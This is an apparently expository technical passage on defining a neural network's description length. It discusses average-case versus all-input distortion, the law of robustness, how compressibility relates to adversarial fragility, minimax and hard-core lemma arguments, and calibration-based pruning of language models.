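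If the average distortion is at most ε, at most a fraction ε/t of the inputs can have a distortion of t or more. With ε at 0.01 nats, up to 1% of inputs can have a distortion of 1 nat, or up to 0.05% can have a distortion of 20 nats. For a language model, the average is usually taken over token positions, so the copy could get one token in 2,000 badly wrong, or one in every fourth reply of 500 tokens.

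A stricter tolerance on the average only proportionally reduces the share of inputs that can be affected. A 20-nat change on a single 20-bit pattern adds about 0.00002 nats to the average under a uniform P, so a tolerance of 0.0001 nats would still allow it. To guarantee a change of at most 0.01 nats on every one of the million inputs, the average would have to be below about 0.00000001 nats.

Smoothness keeps an error from being confined to a single point. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function, Lip(f), is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the distance between the two inputs that produce it. If the original and the copy both have Lipschitz constants of at most L, and their outputs differ by t on one input, then they differ by at least t/2 on every input within a distance of t/(4L). But for inputs such as images, the error can still be confined to a region with very little probability.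 An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions, halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by about 10²³⁶.

Smoothness does limit what an attacker can achieve by changing an input slightly, which makes its price in capacity relevant here.

### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smoothness can be expensive. They consider n training points in d dimensions with noisy labels between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. A function fits the data below the noise level by a margin η if its mean squared error on the training points is at most σ² − η, which in practice means that it has memorised some of the noise. With high probability, every such function in a class with p parameters satisfies

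Lip(f) ≥ (η/σ) √(nd/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

About n parameters are enough to fit n points in d dimensions, but the Lipschitz constant of the fitted function is then at least of order √d. Preventing it from growing with d takes about nd parameters. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, the two counts are about 60,000 and 47 million.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
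- The inputs come from a distribution with *isoperimetry*, or from a mixture of such distributions. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes almost the same value on nearly all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property.
- The labels contain some noise.

The proof counts functions, so it connects directly to description length. In simplified form, with random labels of +1 and −1, it runs as follows:

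1. Fix a function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. By isoperimetry, its outputs cluster around one value, so it cannot output +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and −1 on another. One of those two sets of inputs has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. To fit n random points, the function has to land in the unlikely set on a constant fraction of them. The probability of that is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
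3. If the class contains N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large, or exp(log N − nd/L²). A fit is therefore very unlikely unless log N is at least about nd/L².
4. A class with p bounded parameters behaves like a finite one once the parameters are rounded finely enough, and its log N is roughly p.

Picking one function out of N takes log₂ N bits. So a function with Lipschitz constant L that fits random labels needs on the order of nd/L² bits under any code that the sender and receiver agree on before seeing the data.

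The description length depends heavily on the code agreed on before seeing the data. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d+1) numbers are enough for a smooth fit when the inputs are well separated, as random points on a sphere are. Their construction puts a smooth bump at each training input, as high as that input's label. Almost all the numbers are coordinates of the training inputs. A receiver who already had those inputs, as in Blier and Ollivier's codes, would need only the n labels, so the extra factor of d comes from specifying where the points are.

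The constants in the proof are also too large for the result to give useful bit counts. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions with random labels, an exact fit and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the proved minimum is about 6,800 bits, but the labels alone take 60,000 bits. The law is still evidence about how the requirement grows with n and d.

Bubeck and Sellke compared this requirement with real networks, though they call the comparison highly speculative. They guessed that MNIST digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, which would require one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, networks trained to resist attacks on MNIST had begun to succeed at about 200,000 parameters and were still improving at three million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million larger images, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained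 networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

### Does good behaviour on every input need more capacity?

The law supports answering yes only for functions that memorise noise. A simple function can be right on every input and still have a short description. The hand-built parity network, for example, takes only 870 bits to describe. Bubeck and Sellke also point out that the law doesn't apply to a network whose training stops when its error reaches the noise level.

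For functions that do memorise noise, smoothness on average is much easier to achieve than smoothness everywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. Such a function is almost flat nearly everywhere and has steep slopes where random inputs hardly ever fall. The lower bound applies only to the steepest slope.

In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) found a similar requirement for an average. They study classifiers, which have no useful Lipschitz constant because their outputs jump between labels, so they measure the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label, averaged over P. If a classifier fits noisy labels and comes from a class of N functions, this average distance is at most of order √(log N/(nd)), apart from a small floor that shrinks as d grows.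 Keeping the distance constant again requires log N to be about nd. Because the result depends on the number of functions, it applies directly to quantized networks.

The two findings are compatible, since a function can be flat at a typical input and still change its output a short distance away. Together they suggest that networks use the extra capacity for behaviour *near* typical inputs. Neither result covers inputs unlike anything in P, such as a password.

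The law itself also depends on P. Its conclusion concerns the steepest slope anywhere, but its proof needs isoperimetry, a property of the input distribution. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) argues that on general distributions a robust fit may not require nd parameters. Its bound for arbitrary bounded inputs is of order √(n/p), without the factor of d. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026), however, considerably weakens the law's assumptions. It shows that the law also holds when the concentration of outputs is exponential instead of Gaussian, given enough data, and when the training inputs form a Markov chain, in which each input depends on the one before.

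Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, networks in which only the last layer is trained. In their setting, these models remained fragile at every size, while another kind of model became robust at about nd parameters.

Bits are a better unit than parameters here, because a single parameter with enough digits can encode any amount of information. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with one adjustable number that fits three quarters of a set of random labels, with a Lipschitz constant far below the law's lower bound for p = 1. The number selects one of 2^(2^d) functions built into the network's fixed parts, so writing it down takes 2^d bits, which is more than the number of labels. The example therefore violates the law stated in parameters but is consistent with the version in bits.

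For two-layer networks, the weights don't need a limit. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved this for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, up to a logarithmic factor. Each neuron puts a kink in the function along a flat surface, and kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has no kink sharper than 2L, however large the weights are. Shmalo's bound depends on the number of distinct kinks in the function, so redundant neurons don't count towards capacity.

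The law also limits compression. Bubeck and Sellke proved a version for networks with only s nonzero weights, in which s times a logarithm of p replaces p. If a pruned network still fits the noise, removing 90% of the weights raises the minimum Lipschitz constant by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, ignoring logarithms. They add that *distillation*, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network. A compressed network can still be smooth if it fits the noisy labels less closely.

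The implications for errors on new inputs are less clear. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses*, stress that fitting the training data differs from generalization. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between training fit, smoothness and error under attack on new data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address this problem and prove that test error under attack stays at or above the noise level even for a smooth function that fits the training labels closely. Their main lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only as n^(1/d) for n points in d dimensions. With 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, this factor is 1.014, so the bound constrains almost nothing for images.

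### Sensitive directions in compressible networks

The law concerns the total capacity of a class of functions. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) examines how a network's weights are arranged. It focuses on *structured compressibility*, where a few large components dominate each layer and an engineer could drop the rest. The components can be whole neurons or *singular values*, the factors by which a layer stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions.

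Suppose a layer has 100 singular values and the sum of their squares is 100. If they are all equal, each is 1, and the layer doesn't lengthen any input. If only one singular value is nonzero, it is 10. That layer is much easier to compress, since one direction describes it completely, but it makes a small change to the input along that direction ten times larger.

Barsbey and colleagues prove bounds on this effect from both sides. If k of a layer's h singular values dominate and the others make up a share e of their sum, then the largest stretch, ‖W‖₂, satisfies

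√((1 − h e²)/k) · ‖W‖_F ≤ ‖W‖₂ ≤ ((1 − e)/(1 − b)) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F.

Here ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures their overall size, and b measures how unequal the dominant values are. In the example, ‖W‖_F is 10. The lower bound is exact in both cases, at 1 for k = 100 and 10 for k = 1. The upper bound is 100 for k = 1, ten times too high, so the lower bound is the stronger argument that compressibility creates sensitivity within a layer.

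For a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' upper bounds and correct for how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up. The loss under attack is at most the ordinary loss plus a term proportional to this product and to the size of the attack. They tested this bound on small networks that sort digits into two classes. It was about ten times larger than the actual increase in loss, but the two had a correlation of 0.947.

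In larger experiments, they fine-tuned two pretrained image classifiers with a penalty that concentrates the weights in fewer neurons. The classifiers were a Swin Transformer for photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and a vision transformer (ViT) for CIFAR-10. The attack searches for the most damaging change to each image. For such models, the default limit is 2 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel. Robust accuracy is the share of images the model still classifies correctly under attack.

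| Strength of penalty | Swin, ordinary accuracy | Swin, robust accuracy | ViT, ordinary accuracy | ViT, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% | 92.0% | 38.3% |
| 0.005 | 88.7% | 35.7% | 92.1% | 36.9% |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% | 89.3% | 21.9% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% | 87.3% | 12.3% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% | 82.9% | 11.1% |

The Swin results are the clearest, because ordinary accuracy hardly changed while robust accuracy fell by more than three quarters. An average over ordinary images would barely show the difference. The ViT also lost nine points of ordinary accuracy at the strongest penalty, so some of its decline in robust accuracy reflects a general loss of accuracy.

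Barsbey and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism by training small networks with and without a penalty that concentrates the singular values, then comparing 100 attacks on each. The attacks on the ordinary network spread over all 20 leading directions, while those on the compressible one concentrated on a few. An attacker can find these directions without seeing the weights. In one example, an attack with access to the weights settled on a sensitive direction within 6 steps, and an attack that could only query the network's outputs did so in about 200.

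Such directions can also make one perturbation work on many images. When Barsbey and colleagues increased compressibility while holding the overall size of the weights fixed, the networks became vulnerable to these *universal* perturbations. Increasing the overall size instead made the networks more vulnerable only to ordinary perturbations.

Barsbey and colleagues also tested *adversarial training*, which adds attacked images to the training data. They made half of each training batch adversarial, using attacks of up to 8 brightness levels. Robust accuracy was higher overall, but it still fell with compressibility much as before. They then pruned an ordinary and a compressible network trained this way. The compressible network never matched the accuracy of the unpruned ordinary one, with or without an attack. But it held up much better under heavy pruning, so it may still be the better starting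 point for an engineer who has to remove most of a network's filters.

Most of these comparisons are between separately trained networks, not between an original and its compressed copy, and none measures length in bits. They show that one network can be easier to compress than another and about as accurate on ordinary images, yet much more fragile to small changes in those images.

Several earlier studies, however, reported that sparsity improves robustness, and Barsbey and colleagues sometimes saw a slight improvement at weak penalties. The type of sparsity also matters. A penalty that shrinks individual weights, wherever they are, offset some of the harm from concentrating weights in a few neurons, but did not help when the singular values were concentrated. Two existing pruning methods designed for robustness also kept the layers' largest stretch factors low, although neither was intended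 to do this and one uses no adversarial training. Barsbey and colleagues similarly improved robustness under pruning by keeping the dominant components closer to equal in size. Their theory does not cover quantization, which rounds all the weights and does not necessarily concentrate them in a few directions.

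## Can a description length be defined without choosing an input distribution?

The average-case length needs an input distribution because an average needs weights. A definition could try to avoid choosing one in four ways: by requiring exact agreement on every input, by limiting the error on every input, by asking for a short description under every possible P, or by adopting one "universal" P not tied to any particular application.

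### Exact agreement

The exact description length of a network's function is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. This length doesn't depend on the probabilities of the inputs, because the program must match the network on every input, however unlikely.

But the definition treats trivial and serious disagreements alike. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two chips add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, the same weight file produces two slightly different functions. An exact description of either function has to reproduce that chip's rounding to the last digit.

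Those digits can take up most of the message. Suppose a function of 20-bit inputs follows a short rule, but rounding moves the last digit of each output up or down with no pattern. An exact description needs one bit per input to record the rounding, or about a million bits. That is about 700 times as many as the 100 arbitrary exceptions needed, even though those exceptions reverse the answer and nobody would notice the rounding. In a real network, the weights and the chip's arithmetic determine the rounding, so the weight file and a specification of the arithmetic are always enough for an exact description, but there may not be a much shorter one.

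Most rounding differences disappear when we compare only the labels a classifier picks, not its probabilities. But when two labels are nearly tied, a change in the sixteenth digit can still flip the choice. Under the definition, this is a complete disagreement, so a usable definition needs a tolerance.

### A tolerance on every input

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, defines a length that has a tolerance but no distribution. The network f takes an input x and gives a probability to each of two labels, y = 0 and y = 1. Its weights lie in a box W, and w* is the setting to be described. The acceptable weights are

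W_ε = {w in W : |log₂ f(y|x, w) − log₂ f(y|x, w*)| ≤ ε for every x in X and both labels y},

where X is the domain. The length is

C(w*, ε) = −log₂ [vol(W_ε) / vol(W)].

This turns a volume into a length in the same way as for the local volume. But the condition must now hold for every x in X, so the weights w are not acceptable if the two networks differ by too much on even one input.

Bushnaq uses this length to limit the errors of a Bayesian learner, which at first treats every setting in the box as equally credible. For each new input, the learner averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their credibility. It then sees the true label and gives more credibility to the settings that predicted it well. Its error is the expected number of bits needed to code the true labels using its predictions. After N inputs, the total error is at most

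C(w*, ε) + Nε + the total error of w* on the same inputs.

The proof is short:

1. The probability that the learner gives to the whole sequence of N labels is the average, over the box, of the probabilities that the individual settings give to it.
2. Leaving out every setting outside W_ε can only lower this average. The settings that remain fill a fraction 2^(−C) of the box.
3. Each of them gives every label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it, and so gives the whole sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability under w*.
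4. The learner's probability for the sequence is therefore at least 2^(−C−Nε) times that of w*. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

An older version of this argument comes from Solomonoff induction, where the learner averages over all programs instead of all weight settings. A program of ℓ bits contributes at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability it assigns to the data to that average. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) also states this inequality.

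The proof does not depend on where the inputs come from. The theory behind the learning coefficient assumes that all inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, but Bushnaq's bound also holds if a learner sees photographs of animals outdoors and then photographs taken indoors. If C is 1,000 bits, ε is 0.001 bits and the learner sees 100,000 photographs, its total error exceeds that of w* by at most 1,100 bits, or 0.011 bits per photograph.

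The guarantee covers only the total, so most of those 1,100 bits could fall just after the switch to indoor photographs. It also requires the learner to keep learning from true labels, so it does not cover later errors by a network whose weights are frozen before release. If w* is itself wrong about indoor photographs, the bound is correspondingly weak.

C is never shorter than the corresponding average-case length when w* gives the true label probabilities. To see this, take any acceptable setting w. On each input x, its divergence from the truth is

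KL = Σ_y f(y|x, w*) [log₂ f(y|x, w*) − log₂ f(y|x, w)] ≤ ε,

because each bracket is at most ε and the probabilities add up to 1. If the divergence is at most ε on every input, so is its average over any distribution on X. The all-input set therefore lies inside the average-case set and has no more volume, so its length is at least as great, although Bushnaq guesses that it would tend to be smaller.

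The all-input length can be much larger than the average-case length. In the digit network of Scherlis and Belrose, weights from pixels that were never lit added nothing to the average-case length. Suppose a similar network has 100 such pixels with ten weights each, every weight ranges from −1 to 1, and each must stay within 0.01 of its original value to meet the all-input tolerance. Each weight then takes log₂(2/0.02) ≈ 6.6 bits, so the thousand weights add about 6,600 bits to the all-input length.

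Those bits count only if X contains images that light those pixels. Bushnaq points out that if an image classifier will never receive images above some brightness, leaving them out of X may shorten C and tighten the bound. So someone still has to choose a domain, but they don't have to specify how often each input occurs.

For some models, C is infinite unless the domain is bounded. Consider a model with a single weight w that gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). Let w* be 1 and w be 1.01. At x = −10, the two log-probabilities of label 1 differ by 0.14 bits, which may be tolerable, but at x = −1,000 they differ by 14 bits. Each doubling of the largest allowed |x| halves the acceptable range for w and adds one bit to C. If x can be any number, only w* itself is acceptable, and C is infinite.

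Measuring C is also harder than measuring an average-case length. We can estimate an average from a random sample of inputs, but the largest difference in the sample is only a lower bound on the largest difference across X. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate C for a real network and whether C follows a law like the one that defines the learning coefficient.

### A short description for every distribution

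A definition could also consider every input distribution P at once. Requiring a single description to be accurate under every P amounts to requiring accuracy on every input, because P can put all its probability on one input. The definition can instead let the description vary with P. For a function f with one-bit outputs, let s be the smallest number of bits such that, for every P, some s-bit description agrees with f with probability at least 1/2 + γ on inputs drawn from P. Here γ is the advantage over random guessing, which agrees with f with probability 1/2.

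This length can be much shorter than an exact one. For example, a function might follow a short rule except on 100 arbitrary 20-bit inputs. The rule alone is almost always right under a uniform P, but it is right only half the time under a P that puts half its probability on the exceptions and spreads the other half over the remaining inputs. In a long list of random sets, each containing half of all inputs, about one set in 2¹⁰⁰ contains all 100 exceptions. If the sender and receiver share this list, the sender can give the position of the first such set in about 100 bits, while an exact description of the exceptions takes 1,475 bits. Reversing the rule's output on that set gets every exception right and about half of the other inputs, so accuracy under the second P is about 75%.

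Game theory limits how far apart the two lengths can be. In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young consider a game in which a describer picks an s-bit description and an opponent picks an input. The describer wins if the description is right on that input.

1. By assumption, for every distribution P from which the opponent might draw the input, the describer has a description that wins with probability at least 1/2 + γ.
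2. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that announcing a strategy first is no disadvantage in such a game, as long as the strategy can be random. So there is a random mixture of descriptions that is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ on *each* input.
3. Draw k descriptions from this mixture and let them vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, the majority is wrong on a given input with probability at most e^(−2kγ²).
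4. The expected number of inputs on which the majority is wrong is then at most |X| e^(−2kγ²), where |X| is the number of inputs. If k is larger than ln|X|/(2γ²), this is below 1, so at least one choice of k descriptions gives the right majority on every input.

Together these k descriptions reproduce f exactly, so the exact length is at most about k times s. For 2²⁰ inputs and γ = 0.25, k is 111. If 100 bits were enough for every P in the example, the vote would take about 11,100 bits, 7.5 times as many as a list of the exceptions. Far fewer descriptions are needed if each is more accurate. If each P has a description that is right 99% of the time, a sharper version of step 3 reduces k to 9.

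For small domains, then, "a short description for every P" is close to "a short description for all inputs". But the factor k grows in proportion to the length of the input, so the connection is much weaker for language models. For a yes-or-no property of a model's response, such as whether it refuses a request, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and contexts of 1,000 tokens give a k of about 92,000 for γ = 0.25 and about 7,100 for 99% agreement. The losslessly compressed weights of Llama-3.3-70B already give an exact description in 96 gigabytes, so a factor of 92,000 yields a shorter one only if s is below about one megabyte.

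Lipton and Young also applied the argument to the opponent's side and found that the hardest P can be concentrated on a short list of inputs. Suppose that any circuit (an arrangement of logic gates) that correctly answers a yes-or-no question on all n-bit inputs has an encoding of at least 27ns bits. Then, for large enough n, there is a list of 9s inputs on which every circuit encoded in s bits gets at least a sixth wrong. A single test set would therefore rule out every description that is much too short. But the theorem shows only that this list exists. The list depends on the function, and finding it is a hard computational problem.

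### The hard-core lemma

The number of votes depends on |X| because the majority has to be right on every input. If the majority can be wrong on a small share of inputs, the number of votes no longer depends on |X|. This result is a form of the *hard-core lemma*, which Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995. The lemma is usually stated for circuits, with size measured in gates.

Barak, Hardt and Kale, in *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections*, start from a weaker assumption than Lipton and Young. Only *smooth* distributions, which give no input more than 1/δ times its uniform probability, need a circuit of size s that is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ. They build the majority by *boosting*:

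1. Give all inputs the same weight, and find a circuit that does better than guessing.
2. Reduce the weight of the inputs that the circuit got right, then rescale the weights, with a cap so that the distribution stays smooth.
3. Find a circuit that does better than guessing under the new weights, and repeat.

After about (4/γ²) ln(1/δ) rounds, a majority vote of the circuits is correct on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, that is about 300 rounds, whether the inputs are 20 bits or 1,000 tokens long.

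The lemma's name comes from reading this result in the other direction. If every circuit of a certain size is wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs, then there is a sizeable set of inputs, called a *hard-core set*, on which every sufficiently smaller circuit does little better than guessing.

The lemma still depends on a starting distribution over the inputs, P. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) states it for any class of functions and any choice of P. P determines which other distributions count as smooth, and the majority vote may be wrong with probability δ under P. Suppose δ is 0.01 and an input has probability one in a billion under P. No smooth distribution can give that input a probability above one in 10 million, so every circuit in the vote can be wrong on it. The lemma covers many distributions near P, which helps someone who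 knows P only roughly, but it doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on inputs that are very rare under P.

Recent work shows that the factor 1/γ² in the number of votes is mostly unavoidable. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) proved this in *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* for smooth distributions and a limited range of circuit sizes. Kumar (2025) gives a shorter proof in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* that covers almost all sizes and every distribution. Kumar's proof shows that, for some functions, no circuit of size s reaches an accuracy of 1 − δ on uniform inputs, even though every distribution has a circuit of size about sγ² with an advantage of γ.

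Even when labels are random, a short description can do better than guessing. Suppose each of the 2²⁰ inputs has a random label, so an exact description takes about a million bits. If we divide the inputs into groups of 100 and record only the more common label in each group, that label will by chance cover about 54 of the 100 inputs on average. So 10,486 bits, 1% of the full table, give an accuracy of 54%. An opponent could defeat this scheme by choosing a P that balances the two labels within every group. Kumar prevents this by first flipping some labels according to a pattern that a small circuit can generate, and proves that for every P some such pattern restores the imbalance. Each P can therefore have a short description that beats guessing, even when no comparably short description is accurate across all the inputs.

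### Random descriptions that are right on average

Daniely and Granot (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, describe a function f with a random message, from which the receiver rebuilds a function f̂. For every input x, the expected value of f̂(x) must equal f(x), and its variance must be at most σ² in every direction of the output. The *approximate description length* is the number of bits the message needs when σ = 1.

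The guarantee holds on each input without choosing an input distribution P, but it is an average over messages, so a particular message can be badly wrong on some inputs. The mixture of descriptions in the minimax argument has the same kind of guarantee. In both cases, it follows that for any P, at least one message or description has a small average error over P.

Guaranteeing that one message is accurate on many inputs at once takes more bits. Averaging the functions from 16/ε² messages reduces the standard deviation to ε/4. Daniely and Granot repeat this about log₂(dm) times, where d is the number of outputs and m the number of inputs, and take the median. For at least one set of messages, this median is within ε of the original function on all m inputs. As in the minimax argument, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

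For one layer of weights, the random message is a *sketch*. The sender picks weights at random, with larger ones more likely, and sends their positions and values, with the values scaled up to compensate for the weights left out. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, whose weights have a variance of 1/1,000, as is usual at the start of training, the formula gives 2,001 sampled weights at 52 bits each, or about 104,000 bits. The full layer takes 16 million bits at 16 bits per weight.

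This much shorter description does not give a usable copy of the layer. The guarantee applies to inputs of length at most 1, for which a typical output of this layer is about 0.03, far below the permitted standard deviation of 1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.03 takes about a thousand times as many samples, or 104 million bits, which is more than the original. Daniely and Granot developed the measure to study how many training examples a network needs, and for that purpose the length's growth rate matters more than the number of bits.

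Their definition for deep networks requires a code on each set of at most m inputs. In *Approximate Description Length, Covering Numbers, and VC Dimension*, Daniely and Katzhendler (2022) relaxed it further by requiring the error to be small only on average under each distribution on such a set. They proved that for functions with yes-or-no outputs, the resulting length equals the *VC dimension* up to a constant factor. The VC dimension of a class of functions is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

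The VC dimension is defined without an input distribution P, so a distribution-free length of this kind exists. However, it measures a class of functions, not a single network. A class that contains only one function has a VC dimension of zero, however complicated that function is, because the receiver already knows which function it is. Getting a length for a trained network therefore requires choosing the class it belongs to.

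### The universal distribution

Algorithmic information theory offers a P that does not come from any application. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, in a language where each program marks its own end. The *universal distribution* gives x a probability of

m(x) = 2^(−K(x)),

apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Inputs with short programs, such as a long run of zeros, get far more probability than random strings of the same length.

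The distribution m is called universal because it never gives an input much less probability than a simple distribution does. If a program of K(P) bits can compute P, then m(x) is at least 2^(−K(P)) P(x), up to a constant factor. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that this inequality covers every distribution anyone has ever considered.

Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that for any algorithm that finishes on every input, the average running time on inputs of length n, weighted by m, is of the same order as the longest running time on any input of that length. The sorting method Quicksort, for example, takes time proportional to n log n on average if every ordering of a list is equally likely, but n² in the worst case. The worst cases are typically lists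 that are already sorted or nearly so. Short programs can generate these lists, so m gives them enough weight to make the average also of order n².

In general, a program can find the slowest input of length n by running the algorithm on every input of that length. Given n, the slowest input therefore has a short program, so m assigns it at least a constant fraction of the total probability of inputs of length n. The constant does not depend on n, but it shrinks exponentially with the length of the program that finds the slowest input.

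The theorem is about running time, and Li and Vitányi extend it to memory. It does not show that a compressed network with a small average error under m is accurate on every input. What follows for errors is much weaker. Let d(x) be the distortion on input x, and suppose its average under m is at most ε. No term in the average can exceed the total, so m(x) d(x) ≤ ε, and therefore

d(x) ≤ ε · 2^K(x), up to a constant.

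Ignoring the constant, the table shows what this gives for inputs of different complexity.

| K(x), bits | Largest error allowed by an average of 0.01 nats | Average needed to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 nats | 0.00001 nats |
| 20 | 10,000 nats | 0.00000001 nats |
| 64 | 2 × 10¹⁷ nats | 5 × 10⁻²² nats |
| 16,600 | about 10^4,995 nats | about 10^(−4,999) nats |

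Even 20 nats is a drastic change, so the bound is useless once K reaches 20 bits. A random 64-bit password has a K of around 64 bits. The last row is for 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Ordinary text is more compressible, but a reasonably long prompt still takes far more than 20 bits to describe.

The survey *Average-Case Complexity* extends Li and Vitányi's argument to heuristic algorithms, which may fail on some inputs. The same argument could rescue the bound only if the inputs were longer than the networks. A program that contains the original network and its copy can run both on every input of a given length and print the input on which they differ most, so the K of that input is no larger than the program's length. But for Llama-3.3-70B the program would include at least the original's weights, which take some 770 billion bits even after lossless compression, while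 writing out 1,000 tokens directly takes only 16,600 bits. Lipton and Young similarly object that the distributions used in such arguments produce inputs that are hard only for programs exponentially smaller than the inputs.

The exponential factor can actually occur and is not just a result of loose mathematics. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) constructs a predictor that matches an ideal one except after a particular opening sequence, when it guesses at random for a while. The opening is rare under the universal mixture, so the average KL divergence can be made as small as one likes. But in one environment the opening is certain to occur, and there the total squared error grows exponentially with the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The paper proves that this can happen in infinitely many environments.

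Another obstacle is practical, since no algorithm can compute m exactly. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes how one would sample from the closely related distribution for sequences by feeding random bits to a universal computer. It also defines a computable version for training networks, but using a computable version means choosing a particular distribution again. Even the exact m depends on the programming language that defines K. If translating between two languages takes 100 bits, their values of m(x) can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰.

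### Is description length inherently relative?

One could reply that every description length depends on a choice of language, and Kolmogorov complexity is still meaningful. Changing the language adds at most the length of a translator to a function's description. That length is the same for every function, so the choice of language matters little for functions with long descriptions.

The effect of changing the inputs has no such limit, which is the best argument for calling description length inherently relative. The choice of inputs can even change which of two functions is simpler. Suppose function A follows a 50-bit rule with 100 arbitrary exceptions among the 20-bit inputs, and function B follows a 500-bit rule with no exceptions and no good shorter approximation. On uniform inputs, with a tolerance of one error in 10,000, A takes 50 bits and B about 500. If the description must be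 correct on every input, A takes more than 1,500 bits and B still takes 500. No fixed correction, such as the length of a translator, can reconcile the two rankings.

The argument for defining a description length without an input distribution is that an all-input length requires only a set of inputs, and a language model's design already supplies that set: every sequence of tokens up to the longest the model accepts. Nobody has to estimate how often a password or an attack will occur. With the same distortion and tolerance, this length is at least as great as the average-case length for any P and the all-input length for any smaller domain. It is finite because the weight file is an adequate description. In this sense, a network has a description length that does not depend on which inputs anyone considers likely.

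This argument is correct about the definition, which requires a set of inputs but no probability distribution. However, the largest possible set is rarely the one that matters. Almost every sequence in it is a random jumble of tokens, and the tolerance applies to these as strictly as to real requests. Two models that respond identically to everything people write could therefore have very different description lengths over all inputs, because they continue nonsense differently. Excluding nonsense would make the comparison more relevant, but some attacks on language models also look like nonsense, so anyone making a safety claim needs to justify excluding each kind of input.

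## What does ordinary compression change when the average score stays the same?

Most methods for compressing a language model ignore its final answers. They go through the network one layer at a time and choose compressed weights that change the layer's outputs as little as possible on the calibration data. For a layer with weights W, Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, state the aim as finding compressed weights Ŵ that minimise

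‖WX − ŴX‖²,

where X holds the inputs that reach the layer while the model reads the calibration data. The usual sample is 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, often web text. Three widely used methods pursue this aim in different ways:

- *GPTQ* rounds weights to 3 or 4 bits, and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the error.
- *SparseGPT* prunes weights and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the loss.
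- *Wanda* multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input over the calibration data, removes the weights with the smallest products and leaves the rest alone.

Suppose a layer computes 0.9x + 5z and one of the two weights must be removed. The input x has mean zero and variance 1, while z equals 1 once in 10,000 cases and is otherwise 0. Removing the weight of 0.9 causes an average squared error of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, compared with 5² × 1/10,000 = 0.0025 for the weight of 5. A method that minimises the error on calibration data therefore removes the weight of 5, and the output is off by 5 whenever z is active. *Magnitude pruning*, which removes the smallest weights without using any input data, removes the weight of 0.9 instead. This keeps the response to z, but the output is typically off by about 0.9 on all other inputs.

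A larger calibration sample would not save the weight of 5. The usual 262,144 tokens already contain about 26 cases in which z is active, but the weight survives only if z is active in more than 0.81/25 of the sample, or about one case in 31. Changing the mix of texts could make z active that often.

Ignoring the data can do more damage than using it. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and measured how much of its performance remained across four areas. Magnitude pruning, which uses no data, preserved 9.5%. Wanda and SparseGPT, both calibrated on web text, preserved 34% and 40%.

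### Pruned image classifiers

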